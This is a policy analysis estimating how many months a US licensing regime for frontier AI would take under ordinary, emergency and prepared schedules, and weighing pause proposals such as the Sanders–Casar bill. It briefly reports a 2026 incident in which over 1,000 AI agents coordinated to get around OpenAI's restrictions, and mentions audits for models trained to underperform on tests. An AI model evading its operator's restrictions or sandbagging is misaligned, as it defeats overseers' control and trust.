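The schedule allows 38 months for a statute because divided government could delay it. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, vetoes, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats could keep many AI proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election cycle. The Congress elected in 2028 convenes in January 2029, 25 months after December 2026. Dodd-Frank became law 13 months after the Treasury's plan, and adding those 13 months gives 38.

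The low column adds up to 22 months and the high column to 118, or almost ten years. Everything would have to go well at once to reach the low total, or badly at once to reach the high one. Components could also take longer than their high values. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

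### Three schedules

The ordinary schedule uses the middle column throughout. It is somewhat optimistic for ordinary conditions, because Dodd-Frank followed a financial crisis, and without a crisis Congress may never pass a licensing law.

The emergency schedule uses the low column for every component except inspectors. Congress can vote quickly, include funding in the law and allow an interim final rule, but it can't give inspectors experience with a technology that nobody has inspected, so the inspectors still take 18 months.

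In the prepared schedule, the same emergency arrives after the government has drafted the bill and the rule, chosen an official to run the agency, and trained its inspectors. Most of the durations in this schedule are guesses. It allows one month each to release the money, publish the rule and send out the inspectors. For comparison, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention began work within weeks of the treaty taking effect. Updating the tests takes three months, because some will have gone out of date.

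| Term | Ordinary | Emergency | Emergency, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Money and appointments | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Rule and court review | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Hiring and qualification | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| Evaluation procedure | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Longest of those three | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| Review of the first application | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Months to first full license** | **69** | **31** | **12** |

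If the process started in December 2026, Northmoor could expect a full license in September 2032 on the ordinary schedule, July 2029 on the emergency schedule, and December 2027 if the preparation had already been done.

On the ordinary schedule, the evaluation procedure finishes last of the three parallel jobs, one month after the rule. If the agency wrote its procedure as fast as the EU wrote its code, it would save 16 months on that job but issue the license only one month earlier, because the rule would then finish last. If it also cut the rule to 18 months, the license would come 7 months sooner. A 12-month stay would make the rule the longest job and raise the total to 80 months. If training waited for the final rule, the total would be 86 months, even without a stay.

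Twenty-five months is probably too short for this stage. If each of the three jobs had an even chance of being finished by month 25, and their delays were unrelated, the agency would have a one-in-eight chance of finishing all three by then.

In the emergency schedule, the date of the first license depends on when inspectors are trained. The rule is ready 12 months before they are, so a one-year stay would not delay the first license if the agency won the case and developers kept letting trainees visit in the meantime. If the agency lost and the rule was vacated, replacing it would take about 15 months on the earlier estimate, and the first license would slip from month 31 to month 46.

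The 18 months for inspectors could be disputed, because emergencies can speed up hiring enormously. The Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created in November 2001, had federal screeners in more than 400 airports a year later, but screeners follow a routine that they can learn in a few weeks.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes a stronger case for speed. It proposes putting human inspectors inside AI companies with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors would need no new technology. The article argues that a government could set this up quickly at home after a political shock, but it doesn't estimate how many months that would take. However, the inspectors would mainly look for prohibited training and research, which is easier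 than judging whether Northmoor's model is safe enough to license.

An agency that starts with borrowed inspectors and AI engineers might carry out its first credible inspection in 9 months instead of 18, which would shorten the emergency schedule from 31 months to 22. But the agency would then have to defend its first decisions with inspectors who had almost no experience of the job, so 31 months seems safer if it must be able to refuse a license and win the lawsuit that follows.

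With preparation, the application review takes up half of the 12 months. Congress might try to shorten it with a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's testing center to evaluate each model, but would let the developer release it if the center missed its deadline. The effectiveness of that requirement would depend on whether the center had the capacity to finish on time. Developers could do more to shorten the review by submitting models for voluntary testing before the law passed.

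A dormant statute would remove the last two months of legislating, for a total of 10 months.

### If the goal is something less than a full license

A full license takes longest because it needs every component. Other instruments need fewer:

| Goal | What has to be ready | Ordinary | Emergency | Emergency, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | Statute | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Registry | Statute, money, registration system | 46 | 13 | 4 |
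| Provisional license | Statute, money, rule | 58 | 13 | 4 |
| Full license | Everything | 69 | 31 | 12 |

The stop order needs no new agency if the law gives the power to an official who already runs a department, as the FRONTIER Act does with the Secretary of Commerce. Using existing powers can be even faster. In June 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme," though no statute set a standard for getting permission.

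The ordinary schedule allows 12 months to build the registry after funding arrives. A Canadian official gave the same estimate for a registry unrelated to AI in parliamentary testimony (openparliament.ca), which covered regulations, computer systems, investigators and hiring. New York, which had an established regulator, took almost 11 months. The emergency schedule allows six months, roughly the time China's regulator needed to publish its first list.

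The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement would take effect one year after enactment. If Commerce's funding arrived as late as it has on average in recent years, a new office would have about two weeks to build the registry.

In ordinary politics, a provisional license takes longer than a registry because the agency can't issue one until the full rule is finished. If Congress wrote the license conditions into the statute, the agency could issue provisional licenses in month 34 instead of month 58. In an emergency, a quick rule can create the registry and the provisional license together, since developers identify themselves to the agency when they apply.

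The need for inspectors delays the emergency schedule but does not affect any of these three dates. A government that only wants to stop a dangerous model, or find out who is training one, should spend its first months on legal powers and data. The 18 months matter if the government wants to let training continue under conditions it can check.

### Four to six years, or a few days

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that Washington could start slowing AI development with "little setup time." One reader replied that an enforceable rule would realistically take four to six years. The reader allowed 8 to 15 months for a statute, based on Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, and 12 to 24 months for notice and comment, for a total of 20 to 39 months. The remaining time, roughly 28 to 33 months, would have to cover appropriations, staffing and lawsuits, which the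 reader described without estimating how long they would take.

The estimate is about right for ordinary politics. Under this schedule, the rule takes effect after 22 + 12 + 24 = 58 months, or almost five years, and a one-year stay would make it almost six. The reader's 15 months for Dodd-Frank was a little too short.

The estimate of four to six years doesn't fit well with the reader's assumption that political will "exists from day one and never wavers." A Congress with that much will would probably also appropriate the money in the same law and allow an interim final rule. On the emergency schedule, the rule takes effect after 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 months. Four to six years is therefore a better fit for a government that wants a licensing regime but has other priorities.

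Another reader objected that emergency bills can go from draft to signature "in a matter of mere days", and cited the September 11 attacks, Covid-19 and the financial crisis. Congress did authorize military force three days after the attacks, and it passed the 2008 bank rescue within two weeks of receiving the Treasury's proposal. The Treasury was buying shares in banks within a month of the bill's passage.

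But those laws gave powers or money to departments that already knew how to use them. A licensing law would also need trained staff and tests that don't yet exist. The second reader is right about the bill, and about stop orders, which need little besides the bill. For a full license, though, passing the law in a week instead of two months would only shorten the emergency schedule from 31 months to about 29.

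The first reader also noted that the group's median forecasts for AI that can fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030. The ordinary schedule ends after that range, and the emergency schedule ends within it. The reader concluded that supporters should start by drafting a bill. That is sensible, but a draft alone shortens the schedule by about two months. The prepared schedule is 19 months shorter than the emergency one, and 15 of those months come from having trained inspectors and tests ready.

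### What researchers have estimated

Researchers have published few numerical estimates. Mark and Scher write that creating a new executive agency "could take years", which is no more precise than the ranges from Stanford and Belfield.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives estimates for single components. They cover the time to design and implement each one, assuming political will like that after September 11:

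- A registry of AI chips or data centers would take less than a year.
- Inspectors with enough access to review a developer's code would take one to two years.
- A better science of evaluations would take one to five years.

The paper calls its assumptions very optimistic and expresses low confidence in most of its figures. Even so, the first two estimates fit the emergency schedule well, with 6 months for a registry and 18 for inspectors, but the third, for evaluations, does not. With the paper's ranges for inspectors and evaluations and the emergency values for everything else, the total is 25 to 73 months.

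That range depends mostly on what counts as a finished evaluation procedure. The emergency schedule's 9 months are enough to write one, but the same paper warns that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed a model's full abilities. If Congress required that proof before the first license, evaluations would probably replace inspectors as the slowest component, and 31 months would be far too short.

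The totals seem at least plausible when compared with past regimes. Counted from enactment, the three schedules take 47, 29 and 10 months. The ordinary schedule's 47 months fall between the roughly 36 months the nuclear regime took to issue its first operating license and the 74 months the chemical program took to approve its first plans. The prepared schedule matches the 10 months the Aeronautics Branch took to certify its first biplane.

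## Which components need the time a pause would give

On the emergency schedule, Northmoor receives its first full license 29 months after a licensing law is enacted. Northmoor and its competitors could train several generations of models in that time, so some supporters of licensing also want a pause.

The most direct proposal is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. As they summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. Licensing would directly follow the pause. Companies would need the government's authorization to develop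 the most advanced models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, and it was still in committee in November. Sanders demanded a pause again in a Senate speech on December 2, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

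### The argument in five premises

The case for combining a pause with licensing can be put like this:

1. A license worth trusting requires a law, rules, a registry, inspectors, tests and money.
2. Some of these take time that extra money can't remove.
3. Models that companies build in the meantime could do serious harm.
4. The government can't do the slow work beforehand, and interim measures can't protect the public while it catches up.
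5. The government would actually spend a pause building the regime.

A full license needs every component, but an agency could issue provisional licenses with much less. China's regulator did approve chatbots before anyone had published a test, but its officials already knew how to judge content. An American AI agency would have few experienced reviewers and would have to defend its refusals in court.

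Money spent on AI might speed up some of this work, but comment periods, court cases and supervised inspections would still take about as long. AI systems could save a lot of labor by drafting rules, writing test tasks and searching training logs. The AI Futures Project suggests that automated auditors could review a company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform on tests.

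The sponsors' main evidence of harm is the OpenAI breach of July 2026, in which more than 1,000 agents coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Those agents ran on existing models, so a ban on new training that began that month would not have stopped them. The breach is therefore better evidence for controls on internal use than for a pause in training.

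The speed of progress is a better reason to worry about the next models. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If the faster rate held, a 29-month wait would bring about as much progress as 58 months at the earlier rate.

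A pause would also delay any good those models might do, such as the economic growth and new cures mentioned by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP proposes shifting resources away from automated AI research only if that research crosses danger thresholds chosen in advance. That is a reasonable way to limit the delay, but it requires somebody to measure reliably whether the research has crossed those thresholds, which the government can't yet do.

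The last premise, that the government would use the time well, has little support. DHS took more than five years to approve its first chemical security plans, and mostly not for lack of money. The company pauses of 2026 haven't helped the government much either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its own security and the model's alignment. If Northmoor did the same, better security would make it easier to license but wouldn't give the government any more trained inspectors.

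Supporters can reply that a legal pause would put far more pressure on the government to finish, because every developer would be waiting on it. That seems right if the pause ends only when the agency is ready. If the pause has a fixed end date, developers could wait for that date instead of pressing the government.

### Two tests for each component

A freeze on frontier training could make a component faster to build, or reduce harm from new models while the government builds it. These are judgments that assume developers obey the freeze.

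| Component | Would a freeze speed up the work? | Would it make the wait safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | No. The delay comes from disputes over votes and state laws | Only if the freeze starts first, under another law or by agreement |
| Money and appointments | No. Congress can put the money in the licensing law | Yes, but an advance from the Treasury would remove most of the wait |
| Rules and court review | Slightly. Definitions would go out of date more slowly, but comment periods and lawsuits would take as long | Yes, unless an interim rule is already in force |
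| Registry | No. Forms and computer systems don't depend on new models | Partly. Without a list of large clusters, officials would struggle to check the freeze |
| Hiring and courses for inspectors | Slightly. Some engineers might be free to join | Yes |
| Supervised inspection practice | Open. Companies could host more visits, but trainees would see no new frontier runs | Yes |
| Evaluation procedures | Open. Test writers could clear their backlog, but would then lack new models to learn from | Yes for new models, less for existing ones that get better tools |
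| Review of the first application | Probably. Reviewers would have fewer models to examine, and those would change less | Yes |

A pause would make most of these waits safer but would clearly shorten few of them. The case for a pause therefore depends mainly on how dangerous the next models would be, and only a little on how much it would speed up the agency's work.

A pause can't easily provide time to pass the licensing statute, because a compulsory pause needs legal authority too. If Congress puts the pause in the licensing law, the pause can't cover the 2 to 38 months it takes to pass that law. Congress could pass a shorter bill first. According to Reason, Casar said on a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, might attract some Republicans. A shorter bill could start the pause sooner, but it would use up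 some of the political pressure that supporters need for the longer one.

Supervised practice is the most important of the open entries, because the wait for qualified inspectors delays the emergency schedule. If a freeze freed enough staff at Northmoor and nine other developers, each could host four visits a year instead of two. With two trainees on each of the 40 visits and five visits needed per trainee, the agency could qualify 16 inspectors a year. Its first 12 would be ready in 9 months instead of 18, and it would issue the first full license in month 22 instead of month 31.

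However, Congress could order those extra visits without a freeze. Inspectors trained during a freeze would have studied old training logs but never watched a frontier run in progress. But they could get excellent practice at finding hidden training runs by policing the freeze. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger, since no inspectorate has trained under such conditions.

The uncertainty about evaluation procedures matters less, because faster test writing would bring the first license forward by at most a month on the ordinary schedule and not at all on the emergency one.

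The Sanders–Casar bill might also hinder this work. Reason points out that it would ban possession of any system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have claimed that today's models can already do that. If a court agreed, inspectors and test writers could lose the models they most needed to study, unless the law made an exception for them.

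### Preparing beforehand and covering the gap

The weakest part of the argument for a pause is the claim that the government can't do the slow work beforehand. Preparing early cuts the emergency schedule from 31 months to 12, much more than a pause is likely to cut it. Most of the main alternatives to an immediate pause rely on early preparation, but they disagree about what to prepare.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the capacity to regulate now and to regulate later, if it becomes necessary. They expect recruitment, secure testing and flexible legal powers to take years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. Their proposals include:

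- reports from developers to the government, and later audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- a reserve corps of outside experts whom the government could call on in an emergency
- a permanent legal basis and more money for the Commerce Department's testing center

They would spend almost without limit on this because they think the stakes are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, but they oppose an early licensing regime. They argue that governments have been bad at predicting where technology will go and that rules are hard to change once in place. Restrictions in democracies might also do little good if authoritarian states carried on.

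Winter and Bullock's plan would supply most of what the prepared schedule needs, including the slowest parts. It would help less with the law itself, because they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, since a government could use them to punish its enemies. The country could therefore have trained inspectors but no authority to refuse a license. That may be an acceptable tradeoff, because in an emergency Congress can pass a law faster than anyone can train an inspector.

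They also take seriously the objection that regulators able to act will look for reasons to do so. They answer that elected officials should oversee the regulators and that most of the proposals, such as better testing, are hard to abuse. This is convincing for testing, but less so for mandatory reports, which a government could use to find out about a company it disliked.

A narrower approach is to prepare only what officials must have on the first day of a crisis, which might include a draft law, an inspection procedure, intelligence on large computing sites and a plan for talks with China. Few people now work on checking what AI companies do, but a serious crisis would bring in many more people and much more money. Elaborate devices for monitoring chips could therefore wait until there are more engineers to build them.

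This is good advice for work that money can speed up. After a crisis, the government could hire dozens of teams to write tests, or pay hundreds of experts to attempt the tasks. But the number of AI developers for trainees to visit would not grow in proportion to the budget. Inspectors therefore belong on the list of things to prepare early, although a government that cared only about the first day might leave them out.

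The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI is likely to cause human extinction, wants governments to build the means to halt AI development before they decide to use them. In 2025 its researchers called these means an "off switch", a combination of laws, institutions and technical tools for restricting dangerous AI around the world. They favored following it with an international halt.

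Much of what a halt requires would also serve a licensing agency, which needs to know where the large clusters are and have the right to inspect them. But a halt could start without a test of whether a model is safe, because inspectors would only need to recognize prohibited training. People who doubt that anyone can write such a test have a good reason to prepare for a halt first. One objection is that a government able to stop all frontier training could abuse that power. Another is that an international halt would need the agreement of rival governments.

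The AI Futures Project would close the gap with simple limits instead. Its first option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computers to serve customers, leaving none for training. Harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the pause at first, though auditors inside the companies would be better. Companies could still prepare training data for later, and researchers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

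The next option would let some research resume. Companies might have to use 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Suppose Northmoor has 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Its planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 289 days on all of them. On the remaining 5%, or 1,000 chips, it would take almost 16 years.

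While the government improves its tests, an auditor can check these shares without deciding whether any model is dangerous. Another option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. AI Futures Project would prefer the final system to limit risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. It acknowledges that this would take the most preparation and would be easier for a hostile government to abuse than a simple limit on computing.

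Its plan is a useful compromise, but it wouldn't avoid a pause, because the first option is a pause and the second would stop most frontier training. The plan mainly shows that a government could start with crude limits before it had built a licensing system. It would still need legal authority for those limits, which existing statutes probably don't provide.

The slow work could be done early, but hardly anyone in the United States has done it. Supporters of a pause can fairly argue that a government that hasn't prepared before a crisis will need time afterward. Their case that building the regime requires a pause therefore depends on a political prediction that the government won't prepare in advance, and a single budget that funded the work could change that.

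### How long the pauses would last

None of the pause lengths that companies or campaigners have specified would cover the 29 months from enactment to a first full license in an unprepared emergency. The last column measures time from enactment.

| Pause or slowdown | Length | What the government could finish in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining, 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Nothing |
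| Open letter of March 2023 | At least 6 months | A registry and provisional licenses (2 months), if it had prepared |
| American halt until China catches up | About 12 months | A full license if it had prepared (10 months), or provisional licenses if it hadn't (11 months) |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12 to 24 months | At two years, also a registry on the ordinary schedule (24 months) |

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't do so quickly. It also called for policymakers to speed up work on capable new regulators. No leading company announced such a pause.

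If all the AI labs had begun a six-month pause on March 22, 2023, the day the open letter called for one, it would have ended on September 22, before President Biden issued his reporting order or Britain set up its AI institute. Governments might have worked faster with the whole industry waiting, but they did both without a pause.

The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If the estimate is right, an American pause as long as the emergency schedule would leave China ahead for well over a year, unless China paused too. An international agreement could allow a pause of years, but would take longer to negotiate.

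In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slowdown. If development ran at half speed for two years, the government would have 24 months to build the regime, while companies would make 12 months of ordinary progress. Test writers would benefit from continuing to see new models, but the public would face some of the risk that a full pause would avoid.

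A two-year slowdown would still be five months too short on the emergency schedule. If the agency could carry out its first credible inspections in 9 months rather than 18, it would issue a license 20 months after enactment, with four months to spare. The slowdown Amodei has in mind would therefore be long enough only if the inspectors were ready early or Congress accepted less experienced ones.

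The company's own measures are much shorter. Besides the six-week delay, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the security work is good enough. The blog also notes that the company's stock market prospectus mentioned the delay and that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something.

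Amodei argues that six weeks matter in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a licensing agency would need more than six weeks to draft a rule and get it through one White House review.

### A pause that ends when the regulator is ready

The Sanders–Casar pause would have no fixed end date. This would protect the agency from developers who might otherwise sue and stall until that date. It would also, at least in principle, prevent training from resuming before the agency is ready.

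This depends on what "ready" means. The sponsors' summary mentions an agency, rules and a review process, but not qualified inspectors. On the emergency schedule, the agency would have its rule in month 13 and its evaluation procedure in month 16, but its inspectors only in month 25. Under pressure from industry, it could declare itself ready in month 16, nine months before it had inspectors. The damage would be limited because Northmoor would still need authorization before it trained anything, so it would be waiting for a decision instead of the end of the pause.

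A licensing law without provisional licenses would act much like a pause, except that each company's pause would end when it received its license. The choice for Congress is therefore whether to offer provisional licenses, and on what terms.

The greater weakness of such a pause is that people can prolong it without voting for a longer one. Appropriators could leave the agency's budget out of a spending bill. A President could decline to nominate anyone to run the agency, or a minority in the Senate could delay the confirmation vote. A company with the best existing model might quietly welcome a longer pause, because no rival could train a better one. Anyone who wanted to stop AI altogether would welcome it too.

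Because of vacancies, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022. Thousands of appeals piled up, although Congress had not suspended the right to appeal. If an AI licensing agency had too few members to issue licenses for five years, developers would have to keep their training plans on hold for that time.

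Another Sanders bill would make a pause even easier to prolong. S. 4214, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to committee in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI legislation. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes text that would require the later law to end the moratorium expressly. Because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place indefinitely, even if the House, the President and most of the Senate wanted it lifted.

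Some supporters want a condition that no agency could certify. A draft of the data center bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. That may be appropriate for a technology that could end human civilization, but if ordinary frontier training could resume only on the same condition, Northmoor would have no way of knowing what it had to do.

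Congress could reduce the risk of an endless pause by funding the agency automatically, naming an acting head in the law, and asking an outside body to confirm that the agency had met a published checklist. The SEC played a similar role in 2003, when it certified the audit regulator. The law could also set a backstop date, perhaps 30 months after enactment, after which developers could apply for provisional licenses with strict conditions unless Congress voted to extend the pause. That would give opponents of the agency some reason to delay it. But a developer that delayed it for 30 months would get only a provisional license, which would let inspectors into its offices and limit what it could train.
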